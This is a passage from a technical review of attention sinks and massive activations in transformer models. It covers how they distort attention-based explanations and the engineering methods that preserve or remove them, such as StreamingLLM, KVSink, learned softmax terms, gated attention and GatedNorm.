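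Another experiment by Aparin and Gaintseva suggests that an error along a high-variance direction would harm the model more than an error in a random direction. They kept the vector's length and target cosine fixed but tilted the rest of it by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by 15% to 21% when they tilted it in random directions and by 32% to 43% along principal components. Each figure averages only two combinations of model and dataset, and neither test singled out the channels that hold massive activations.

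## How attention sinks distort explanations based on attention

Attention maps look like the easiest way to explain a model's answer because the model already computes the weights, and reading them doesn't require training an SAE or a probe. To find which words of a prompt mattered, a researcher averages the last token's attention to each earlier token over heads, and perhaps layers, then colours the words by weight. In LLaMA3-8B, where 99% of heads have a sink on the first token, this procedure would tend to highlight the first token regardless of the question. Researchers have several ways to correct the maps, but the common ones each fix only part of the problem.

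### Weights without values

Attention weights are only half of what determines a head's output. For token $i$ the head adds

$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, \mathbf{v}_j$$

to the residual stream, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight on token $j$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ is that token's value vector as the head writes it into the stream. Suppose a head gives a sink a weight of 0.80 and a content word a weight of 0.10. The sink's value vector has length 0.1 and the word's has length 2. The sink then adds a vector of length 0.08 and the word one of length 0.20. On the attention map the sink looks eight times as important as the word, but it contributes less than half as much.

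Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed plotting the length of $\alpha_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$ instead of the weight. They tested this on BERT with 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. BERT gives large weights to punctuation, to the special token that marks the start of the input, and to the separator token that marks the end of each paragraph, but by the new measure these tokens generally contributed little. For the separator token, weight and value length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that attended to it more tended to give it shorter value vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

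The correction also revealed a pattern unrelated to special tokens. Rare words had longer value vectors than common ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), while attention weights hardly varied with frequency. BERT therefore discounts common words in a way that a map of the weights cannot show. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched words with their translations more accurately using vector lengths than using attention weights.

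Length still ignores direction, and vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each token's vector reaches along the head's actual output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle \mathbf{o}_i, \alpha_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j\rangle}{\lVert\mathbf{o}_i\rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert\mathbf{v}_j\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{o}_i\rVert}\,\cos(\mathbf{o}_i, \mathbf{v}_j)$$

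These contribution weights sum to 1 over the tokens, and a token whose contribution points against the output gets a negative weight. If two words each add 0.20 in the same direction and the sink adds 0.08 in the opposite direction, the output has length 0.32. Each word has a contribution weight of 0.625, and the sink has a weight of −0.25.

To compare the measures, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked the tokens in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, deleted the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens in every layer, and measured the change in perplexity. If a ranking is good, deleting the highest-ranked tokens should harm the model and deleting the lowest-ranked ones should not. Raw attention did worst, weighting it by the length of the value vectors did better, and also accounting for their direction brought the largest improvement. They did not delete sinks, because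 doing so causes disproportionate damage and would have confounded the comparison. The results therefore provide little evidence about how each measure handles sinks, but they show that raw attention misranks ordinary tokens too.

The first token's attention weight is a very poor predictor of its contribution. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights for later tokens but only 8% for the first token. Value length and direction together explained 73% for the first token, without the attention weight.

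The direction of a sink's value vector also suggests that the sink may not be inert. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector had a cosine of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, which had a cosine of about +0.2 with one another. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily. They conclude that sinks actively cancel the small, irrelevant contributions that build up from many weak attention weights. The test shows that the model depends on this short vector, but a model trained with the vector might also depend on it for reasons other than cancellation.

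If sinks do cancel other contributions, the weight on a sink is also an unreliable guide to how inactive a head is. Cunningham and Muça Cirone approximate the length of the output as

$$\lVert\mathbf{o}\rVert \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2 s^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the sink, $s$ the length of its value vector, $\kappa$ the typical length of the others and $\gamma$ their average dot product with the sink's. Take $\kappa = 1$, $s = 0.5$ and a cosine of −0.2, so that $\gamma = -0.1$. The output is shortest, at 0.41, when the sink gets 76% of the weight. With all the weight on the sink it grows back to 0.5.

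*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. Weighting attention by values handles such a sink correctly, whereas deleting every sink from the attention map would hide a token that affects the output.

Value-based measures don't change the model themselves, but they can help make it more efficient. Cunningham and Muça Cirone cite work that uses them to decide which tokens a model can skip and which entries of the key-value cache it can discard. Measuring more accurately which tokens matter makes it easier to identify computations the model doesn't need.

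### Attention rollout

After the first layer, a token's vector already contains information from other tokens, so a weight on position 7 in layer 20 is not a weight on the seventh word alone. Attention rollout tries to trace the information back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced it. As Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, set it out, the method takes each layer's attention matrix $A^l$, averages it with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the part of the residual stream that bypasses attention, and multiplies the results across layers:

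$$\hat{A}^l = 0.5A^l + 0.5I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^L \cdots \hat{A}^2 \hat{A}^1$$

Each row of $R$ is supposed to give each input token's share of one final vector. Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed better than raw attention with two other importance estimates, one based on blanking out tokens and the other on gradients.

A sink defeats this method because the errors compound. Suppose every token gives half of its attention to the first token in every layer, while the first token can attend only to itself. In one layer, a share of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ moves to the sink and 0.75 stays with the rest of the text. Nothing ever comes back from the sink, so after 12 layers the rest of the text holds

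$$0.75^{12} \approx 0.032$$

and the sink holds about 97%. In a model with 28 layers, the rest would hold about 0.03%.

Rollout's fixed average with the identity matrix makes this worse. A head that attends to a sink with a short value vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so the token keeps nearly all of its earlier content. Rollout nonetheless treats a quarter of that content as replaced by the sink's.

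In *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) plotted attention rollout for two texts in six models, three of the BERT type and three that generate text. Nearly all the weight fell on a few unimportant tokens, such as the BOS token in Llama. The plots for the two texts looked much the same, so they give little information about the input.

In each layer, information either passes through attention or bypasses it, so a 12-layer model has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible paths. Liang and colleagues split rollout into groups of paths with the same number of attention steps. The group with one step is the average of the attention matrices of all layers. In the example above, a path with one step leaves half of the weight outside the sink, and a typical path, with six steps, leaves 1.6%. Rollout adds up all the paths, and the long ones greatly outnumber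 the short ones.

To test how much information about the text remains in these maps, Liang and colleagues trained a second network to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from the maps alone. Before training, they set to zero every value more than three standard deviations above its row's mean, which removed the sinks' largest values. The table gives the percentage of words for which the network found the right grammatical parent.

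| Model | Full rollout | Paths with one attention step | Paths with two steps | Paths with three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 46.2% | 81.3% | 72.9% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 50.5% | 63.6% | 60.6% | 55.2% |
| Gemma2-2B | 44.2% | 62.3% | 57.3% | 51.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 53.8% | 63.0% | 58.9% | 51.0% |

Even with outliers zeroed, the full rollout did worse than the plain average in all four models. Sinks are probably not the only reason. Grammatical links join pairs of words, which suits a map of single steps, and repeated averaging would blur them even in a model without sinks. But the cleaned rollout maps still held information about their sentences. In a separate test with 1,000 sentences, an image classifier that had seen only rollout maps from Llama and Gemma models identified the sentence behind a map from Qwen2-1.5B in 28% of cases, against 0.1% for guessing. With the one-step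 average, it succeeded in 53%.

### Masking the first token and zeroing outliers

The quickest correction is to delete the first token's column and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. In the example with the sink and the content word, this raises the word's weight from 0.10 to 0.50, which looks reasonable. But if an idle head gives 0.99 to the sink and 0.01 to a comma, rescaling raises the comma's weight to 1 and makes the head look like a comma detector. Deleting the column without rescaling avoids this error.

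To mask sinks, a researcher must also know where they are. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 11 model families on long written solutions to mathematics problems. They looked for tokens whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token's vector in the same layer. Besides the sinks at the start of the text, they found secondary sinks that appear only in the middle layers, at any position, on tokens with little meaning. They list secondary sinks in six of the 11 families, all from Alibaba's Qwen line, although their main example, DeepSeek-14B, belongs to a seventh.

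In DeepSeek-14B, the first three tokens are sinks almost throughout the network. The tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of one solution behave normally until layer 22, where a feed-forward block turns their vectors towards the first token's. After that, their vectors are far longer than those of ordinary tokens, and their value vectors are shorter. The secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues studied lasted between 2 and 22 layers. Each draws less attention than the first token, but they appear where the first token's share is lowest.

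Masking only the first token misses secondary sinks, and masking position 1,120 in all layers would remove an ordinary token from the early layers. The cosine test is a better basis for a mask because it finds sinks layer by layer and takes little compute. Wong and colleagues also found that secondary sinks were weak or absent in small base models and became more prominent after extensive training on mathematics. The problem could be worst in reasoning models, whose long written solutions people most want to explain.

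Zeroing outliers, as Liang and colleagues did, doesn't require a list of sink positions, but the outliers themselves raise the cutoff. If six sinks share all the weight equally in a row of 50 tokens, each holds 0.167. The cutoff, three standard deviations above the mean, is 0.182, so none of the six is zeroed. The rule also doesn't distinguish a sink from a word that gets a large weight because it answers the question.

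Some researchers remove sinks inside the running model instead of editing the attention map afterwards. In vision-language models, which take images as well as text, parts of an image can also become sinks, and earlier work tried to redistribute their attention over the rest of the image. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that, in models with full attention, removing a visual sink moves its attention to the sink in the text, not to the relevant object. The answers stay nearly the same but the map changes, so anyone who uses it to crop images, prune tokens or locate objects would get a different result.

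### Removing tokens from the computation

Causal ablation doesn't use attention weights. A researcher removes a token, or blocks attention to it, and measures how the output changes. But sinks also appear very important by this test. In the streaming experiment by Xiao and colleagues, dropping the first four tokens ruined the model's predictions, which would make them the most important tokens in the book, yet replacing them with line breaks did little harm. Deletion can therefore make a token's content seem important when the model only needs some token in that position. Replacing the token tests whether its content matters, so it is more useful for explaining an answer.

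Image generators give a different result. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) studied Stable Diffusion 3, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps and lets all tokens attend to one another. The study blocked the token that received the most attention in each head at each step. In the middle layer where sinks were strongest, that token received about 9.5% of all attention. Over 553 prompts, blocking it changed a standard score of how well the picture matches the prompt by −0.0005 (95% confidence interval −0.0017 to +0.0007). A large share of attention therefore does not prove that a model needs a token.

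When Wu and Summa blocked the sink, the pictures changed about six times as much as when they blocked the same number of random tokens. When they blocked the top five tokens per head, a score trained on human preferences fell by 0.002 and the match with the prompt rose by 0.0011, both changes of less than 1%. The sink's importance therefore depends on whether the researcher measures the match with the prompt or changes in the exact picture.

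### Making a sink carry information

In a standard text generator, the BOS token's vector is the same for every prompt, so it cannot pass on any information about the text. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) changes this in a trained model by letting BOS attend to all later tokens in a single layer while the model reads the prompt. This is the only edit, and the model then writes its answer as usual.

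With the edit, BOS's vector depended strongly on the input. Zhu and colleagues tried to identify which of 500 inputs had produced a given BOS vector by comparing it with the average vector of each input's other tokens. They succeeded in up to 68% of cases with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and up to 97% with Qwen3-VL-8B. Random guessing would succeed in 0.2% of cases.

The models also became more accurate without further training, most clearly on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Averaged over four benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.6%, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, and the text-only Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.9%, compared with 57.3%. The gains were uneven across tasks, and Zhu and colleagues chose which layer to edit separately for each model and benchmark.

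For explanations, the change in attention matters more than the gain in accuracy. The edit reduced the share of attention on BOS by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B but by only 2 points in Llama-3.1-8B, which gained more accuracy. Llama's attention to BOS therefore looks almost the same after the edit, even though BOS can now pass on information from the whole prompt. Automatically discarding the first token, which is right for the original model, could mislead a researcher studying the edited one. Weighting attention by value vectors might show that BOS now contributes more, but not which words of the prompt the contribution came from.

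### Background patches and register tokens

Vision transformers cut an image into small squares, called patches, and treat each patch as a token. Many add a classification token that collects information about the whole image. People plot this token's attention to the patches as a heat map and read the bright areas as the regions the model relied on. Sinks appear in the heat map as bright spots on patches with little information, such as plain sky or wall.

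In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced these spots to patches whose vectors are unusually long. They concluded that the models reuse background patches, which carry little information about the image, to store information for internal computations. To fix this, they added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input during training and ignored them at the output. The long vectors disappeared from the patches, and the attention maps became smooth enough to show the objects. The registers took over the patches' role, so the attention that used to fall on random background patches now goes to tokens that correspond to no part of the image.

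Registers made attention maps cleaner, and classification accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. On tasks that need a prediction for every part of the image, such as labelling each pixel or estimating depth, Darcet and colleagues reported a new state of the art for models trained without human labels. Methods that find objects without labels, which had worked poorly on the larger models, also improved. Unlike weighting by value vectors, adding registers changes the model, so people who only want more accurate image models also have a reason to do it.

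Retraining a model with registers takes a lot of compute, and it may not be necessary. Wu and Summa describe a method by Jiang and colleagues (2026) that moves the long vectors into an extra, untrained token while the already trained model runs, with the same effect as trained registers.

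## What the artifacts cost engineers and how they are removed

Adding registers to vision transformers made attention maps easier to interpret and improved the models' performance. Engineers working on language models have mostly wanted to save memory and computation. Some of their methods preserve the sinks and outliers of a trained model, while others change the model's design so that training is less likely to produce them.

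### Rounding a layer's input to a few bits

The problem an outlier causes is easiest to see in the vector that a layer reads after RMSNorm. In a model with 4,096 channels, the squares of the normalized values sum to 4,096, so no value can exceed 64. Sun and colleagues prove that for any width the limit is the square root of the number of channels. Suppose an engineer stores these vectors in 8 bits, using one evenly spaced grid for every token. If the grid runs from −64 to 64, its 256 levels are 0.5 apart. An ordinary token has values of around 1, and only four or five levels lie between −1 and 1. If the largest value were 8, the levels would be about 0.06 apart, and about thirty would lie in the same range.

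The token with the outlier loses even more detail, because RMSNorm has already shrunk its other channels. If one channel has a value of 60, the other 4,095 have a typical size of 0.35, which is less than one step. This loss matters little if the token is a sink, since the model hardly uses its content, but the loss of detail in ordinary tokens that share the grid does cause harm.

The example leaves out the learned gains, which can shrink an outlier's channel after RMSNorm, and it uses one evenly spaced grid for all tokens, which practical formats do not. The 8-bit format that Qiu and colleagues tested gives each token its own scale for activations and uses floating-point levels, which lie closer together near zero. This format changed their models' scores only slightly, so they concentrated on W4A4. On the simplified grid, the levels of a 4-bit format would be 8.5 apart with a maximum of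 64 and still 1.1 apart with a maximum of 8.

Engineers can also move an outlier out of the activations. SmoothQuant, a method from 2023, divides each channel by a factor and multiplies the matching weights of the next layer by the same factor:

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WS)(S^{-1}\mathbf{x})$$

The diagonal matrix $S$ holds the factors, which engineers compute from sample texts. With a factor of 8, a channel value of 64 becomes 8, and the weights for that channel become eight times larger, so the layer's output stays the same. The larger weights are harder to round.

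### Keeping four tokens in the cache

The key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, grows with the text. Xiao and colleagues showed in their streaming experiment that dropping the cache's oldest entries ruins the output as soon as the first tokens are gone.

This happens because softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens, the sink gets about 96% of the weight, and the other 999 tokens share the remaining 4%. When the sink leaves the cache, the other tokens' scores stay the same, but they now share all of the weight. The head adds the same average of irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream as before, at about 23 times the strength. The same change occurs in every head that relied on the sink, in every layer.

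StreamingLLM, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2023, always keeps the first four tokens in the cache and uses the rest for a sliding window of recent text. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, a history of the method by one of its inventors, perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens. The method requires no training and only a few lines of code. Hugging Face added it to its main library in December 2023, and Nvidia added it to TensorRT-LLM a month later. StreamingLLM keeps the model coherent but does not extend its memory, since everything between the first four tokens and the recent window is lost.

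The need for four tokens comes from how a model is trained. MIT HAN Lab describes two models with 160 million parameters, one trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text. That model needed only that token for streaming, while the ordinary model needed four. The dedicated token also made training converge slightly better.

### Storing the cache in fewer bits

Another way to save memory is to keep every token but round the cached keys and values. Su and Yuan (2025), in *KVSink*, studied how sinks affect this rounding in LLaMA2-7B. The query, key and value vectors of sink tokens are much shorter than those of other tokens. This can widen the range a rounding grid must cover, because the grid has to fit every number that shares it. Suppose, for example, that one channel of the keys lies between 9 and 11 on ordinary tokens and near 0 on a sink. A grid for the ordinary tokens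 alone covers a range of 2, while a grid that includes the sink covers 11.

A sink affects every token if the grid is fixed in advance from sample texts, but it cannot affect its neighbours if the software computes a new grid for each token. Leaving the sinks out of a fixed 4-bit grid reduced the average squared error by 81% for keys and 68% for values. Rounding also disturbs the sinks themselves. Su and Yuan found that it changed the attention scores and the nearly constant vector that a sink adds to a head's output, and that vector reaches every later token.

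Earlier methods therefore stored the first few tokens at full precision. That misses sinks elsewhere in the text, such as the one at position 14 in one of Su and Yuan's examples. Looking for sinks in the attention weights is impractical, because fast attention software never exposes the weights. KVSink looks for massive activations instead:

1. Engineers find, once per model, the layer where massive activations emerge and a channel that holds them.
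2. While the model reads the prompt, the software checks that one channel and picks the tokens with the largest values.
3. It stores the keys and values of those tokens at full precision and rounds the rest.

In LLaMA2-70B with a fixed 4-bit grid, protecting five tokens in this way left perplexity 2.5 above that of the 16-bit cache, while protecting the first five tokens gave a perplexity of 59.5. Su and Yuan also added KVSink to KVQuant, an established method that stores the cache at about 2 bits per number. This lowered LLaMA2-13B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 16.26 to 5.10, compared with 4.57 for the 16-bit cache. When KVQuant already kept the most extreme 1% of numbers at 16 bits, adding KVSink lowered perplexity only from 4.80 to 4.71.

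KVSink would not work on a model that has sinks without massive activations, such as some of the models that Sun and colleagues trained.

### A softmax that need not sum to 1

StreamingLLM and KVSink leave the cause in place, which is that ordinary softmax forces each head to hand out all of its weight. *Off-by-one attention*, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023, adds 1 to the denominator, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) recounts. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, replace the 1 with a learned term:

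$$\tilde\alpha_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{s} + \sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $s$ is a number that each head learns. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms the design, describing a learned bias in the denominator of each head's softmax that lets the head attend to no token.

Suppose $s$ is 10 and 1,000 tokens all score 0. Together the tokens get 4% of the weight, and the other 96% is assigned to no token, so the head can output almost nothing without using a real token as a sink. If one of the tokens scores 12 instead, the tokens together get 88%, almost all of it on that one.

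This change amounts to a gate. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the new weights are the ordinary softmax weights $\alpha_i$ multiplied by one number:

$$\tilde\alpha_i = \alpha_i \cdot \sigma\Big(\log\sum_j e^{x_j} - s\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The tokens' relative weights therefore stay the same, and only the strength of the whole output changes. An ordinary sink has nearly the same effect. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* treats one minus the weight on the sink as an implicit gate that each head sets.

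The formula also shows a weakness, which is that the gate opens wider when the head can attend to more tokens. With $s = 10$ and all scores at 0, the gate is 4% open for 1,000 tokens but 82% open for 100,000. Unless irrelevant tokens score lower in long texts, a head that added almost nothing on a short text will add noise on a long one. A sink on the first token has the same problem if its score stays fixed.

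A more flexible design gives each head a learned key $\mathbf{k}'$ and a learned value $\mathbf{v}'$ that belong to no token:

$$\mathbf{o}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{x_{ij}}\,\mathbf{v}_j + e^{x'_i}\,\mathbf{v}'}{\sum_j e^{x_{ij}} + e^{x'_i}}, \qquad x'_i = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i^\top \mathbf{k}'}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $\mathbf{q}_i$ is the query of token $i$ and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the head's dimension. The score $x'_i$ depends on the query, so the head can be silent at one token and active at the next, whatever the other scores are. The vector $\mathbf{v}'$ lets the head add a constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues, who named massive activations, tried these biases in 2024, and MIT HAN Lab reports that they reduced the extreme values. The gpt-oss design has one number per head in place of these two vectors, so its $s$ is the same for every query and there is no learned value.

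The missing value may be why the gpt-oss models still have some sinks on real tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) offers this hypothesis for the first-token sinks it finds in the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. Qiu and colleagues had described such sinks as largely absent, but they averaged over all layers. In alternate layers of gpt-oss, a token can see only a window of 128 tokens, so the first token soon falls out of reach. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) warns that zero attention to the first token in those layers results from the window and does not mean that the model has stopped using a sink.

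Adding 1 to the softmax denominator lets an attention head give little weight to every token, but a model won't necessarily learn to do this. MIT HAN Lab describes a 160-million-parameter model with this change that still needed several initial tokens for stable streaming.

### Gating the output of each head

Gated attention leaves the softmax alone and scales down what comes out of it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compute the gate from the current token's normalized vector:

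$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

$Y$ holds the outputs of the heads for every token, $X$ holds the normalized residual stream vectors, and $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix. Each gate value lies between 0 and 1. A head can have a single gate or a separate one for each channel of its output. Since the gate does not depend on the attention scores, a head can output almost nothing without raising any token's score, and text length does not directly affect the gate.

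The study tested more than 30 variants of the design, most of them in a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks called experts. In the standard version, the first token received 46.7% of attention on average and 83% in one layer. With the gate, those shares fell to 4.8% and 4%. The gate increased running time by less than 2%.

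A fair comparison with the standard model also has to account for the gate's added parameters, because extra parameters usually help. The table shows the effect of using extra parameters in other ways. All models were trained on 400 billion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Change to the standard model | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
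| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Twice as many key-value heads | 50 | 5.979 | 59.78 |
| 48 query heads in place of 32 | 201 | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| Four more experts | 400 | 5.964 | 58.84 |
| One gate per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| One gate per channel of each head | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82 |

The best gate lowered perplexity by 4.4%, compared with 1.2% for the best use of extra parameters elsewhere. A single gate per head achieved most of the gain while adding fewer than 2 million parameters.

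Gains were smaller in a dense model (one without experts) with 1.7 billion parameters. Qiu, Wang and colleagues narrowed its feed-forward blocks to keep the total size equal. The reduction in perplexity was 1.3% after 400 billion training tokens and 0.8% after 3.5 trillion. The longer run is closer to how companies train models, so the 4.4% figure is probably too optimistic for a finished product.

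Gates also made training more stable. At a learning rate of 0.008, a 48-layer standard model diverged in a run of 1 trillion tokens, while the gated version reached a perplexity of 7.078. This fits the earlier suspicion that outliers matter mostly at high learning rates. But the higher rate explains little of the gated model's improvement in perplexity in this run. At 0.0053, where both versions trained normally, the gated model reached 7.101 and the standard model 7.363.

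Sun and colleagues independently tested gates in their 7-billion-parameter models. Gates that read the current residual stream vector removed nearly all sinks and massive activations with little effect on perplexity, provided that each head or channel had its own gate. A single gate for the whole attention block left more sinks, and gates that read only the position or the token's embedding left strong sinks. Each head therefore needs a way to turn off its output based on the current context.

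Other measurements suggest that gates weaken sinks without eliminating the tendency to form them. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) placed an end-of-text token at various positions in otherwise identical texts. The strongest sink moved to that token in 88% to 95% of the tests without gates and in 71% to 99% with them. Gates reduced the attention the token received by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4.

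### What gated attention costs

A gate adds little overhead at inference but can add a lot during pre-training, because it puts an extra linear layer in each attention block and that layer's activations take up memory. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports alternatives that avoid this memory overhead and reach a comparable training loss. One of them, force-sink masking, makes the sink on the first token stronger than in the standard model but keeps the residual stream vectors much shorter. Engineers who mainly worry about outliers may therefore not need to remove the sinks.

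A more basic limitation, according to a survey by Su and colleagues, is that gates require training a model from scratch. The many models already in use therefore need methods such as KVSink. Su and colleagues also note that the field has no standard evaluation for comparing variants.

For gating to remove sinks, the gates also have to learn to close. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained models of about one million parameters for 1,500 steps. Gating lowered the average share of attention on the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%, but the three runs of the standard model ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so the difference could be chance. The average gate value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the model that Qiu, Wang and colleagues trained. Rizwan and colleagues note that their models are far too small to predict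 the behaviour of a large one, but the open gates are a plausible reason why the sinks stayed.

### GatedNorm

Gated attention does little about residual sinks, the channels that are large on most tokens. In January 2026, Qiu and colleagues published a counterpart for RMSNorm called GatedNorm. If residual sinks exist so that RMSNorm can shrink the other channels, a gate after RMSNorm should be able to shrink them directly:

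$$\mathbf{y} = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathbf{y}' = \sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{down}}\,\mathbf{y})\big) \odot \mathbf{y}$$

$W_{\text{down}}$ compresses the vector to 16 numbers and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands them into one gate value per channel. The bottleneck keeps the cost down. In a model with 2,048 channels and 28 layers, each with two normalization steps, GatedNorm adds

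$$2 \times 2{,}048 \times 16 \times 56 \approx 3.7 \text{ million}$$

parameters, or about 0.2% of a 2-billion-parameter model (the paper says 2%). It slows that model by about 5%, and large mixture-of-experts models by less than 3%.

The table shows its effect on the 2-billion-parameter models. GLU and SwiGLU are common designs for the feed-forward block, and the standard model uses SwiGLU. Linear attention omits the softmax, and the hybrid uses softmax attention in only some of its layers.

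| Design | Peak activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, with GLU in place of SwiGLU | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Linear attention | 510 | 1.933 |
| Hybrid attention | 1,800 | 1.926 |
| Hybrid attention, gated attention and GatedNorm | 780 | 1.918 |

The two gates together lowered the loss by 0.013, or about 1.3% in perplexity. This is slightly more than the 0.011 gap between GLU and SwiGLU, a choice that model builders already take seriously. The gates are worth having, but hybrid attention lowered the loss by 0.038, about three times as much. Adding both gates to the hybrid lowered its loss by another 0.008. The two steps that make up the 0.013 gain, 0.006 and 0.007, are small enough that the random seed might matter, and the table in the paper gives only one loss per design.

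GatedNorm, which gates every normalized vector, removes outliers and improves the model's loss, and these effects are partly separate. A version with one gate value for the whole vector reduced residual sinks about as much as the version with a separate gate for each channel, but its loss stayed close to that of the model without GatedNorm.

### The reported gain of two points

Qiu and colleagues also report that GatedNorm raises average scores by 2 points in larger models. That figure comes from a mixture-of-experts model with 24 billion parameters, whose average over 11 benchmarks rose from 52.71 to 54.79. The comparison model already had gated attention, so the gain does not come from removing attention sinks. The score on one benchmark of competition-level mathematics rose by 8.8 points, from 53.92 to 62.70, while the other ten rose by an average of 1.4 points. A 7-billion-parameter model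 gained an average of 1.4 points over all 11 benchmarks.

They then quantized the 24-billion-parameter models to 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations (W4A4). PreAffine is the learned vector before RMSNorm that moves outliers from the activations into the weights. The scores are averages over the same benchmarks.

| Model | 16-bit | W4A4 | W4A4 with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | 52.71 | 50.89 | 51.23 |
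| Gated attention and PreAffine | 52.99 | 49.84 | 50.23 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | 53.56 |

The reported loss of 1.2 points under W4A4 is a drop from 54.79 to 53.56. With SmoothQuant, the model with gated attention alone loses 1.5 points, so GatedNorm reduces the loss by only about 0.3 points. Without SmoothQuant, it reduces the loss by about 0.5 points. GatedNorm helps more on multilingual mathematics problems, where it reduces the loss with SmoothQuant from 6.7 points to 3.7. For engineers, the more useful result may be that the GatedNorm model scores higher in 4 bits than the model without it does in 16.

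PreAffine lost 2.8 points, more than the model with only gated attention. PreAffine's activations in the residual stream are smaller, but multiplying them by the learned vector recreates the large values just before normalization. Moving an outlier can therefore improve the loss at full precision but make rounding worse.

All of these models had gated attention, so the experiment does not measure how much attention sinks and massive activations hurt performance at four bits. The gpt-oss models don't show this either. OpenAI trained them with the experts' weights, which are over 90% of all parameters, at about 4.25 bits each so that the larger model fits on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. MIT HAN Lab speculates that the learned softmax term helps make this possible. But outliers mainly make activations hard to round, and OpenAI describes low precision only for weights. Its model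 card also doesn't connect the softmax term to the low-precision weights.

### Open-weight models that use the changes

The learned softmax term and gated attention both appear in large models with downloadable weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use the softmax term. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens, uses gated attention. Rizwan and colleagues, drawing on its technical report, write that 69 of its 93 layers use a form of linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory, and the other 24 use gated softmax attention. Alibaba had already used gated attention in Qwen3-Next in 2025.

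The effect on sinks in Kimi K3 is unknown. Its report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks or outliers, and published measurements of gated attention stop at 128,000 tokens, where the results are encouraging. On a test of finding facts in texts of that length, Rizwan and colleagues quote a score of 58.8 for the gated model that Qiu, Wang and colleagues extended beyond its training length, and 31.7 for the ungated one.

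Kimi K3 also uses Attention Residuals, which may work against the gates. They replace the running sum of the residual stream with a softmax-weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs, so a layer can give some outputs more weight than others. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, added this to three existing models and continued their training. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the attention sink grew stronger, and the largest activation rose from below 5 to as much as 28. Mao and colleagues saw massive activations in the same model, so the starting value below 5 suggests that the measurement does not cover the raw residual stream of every token.

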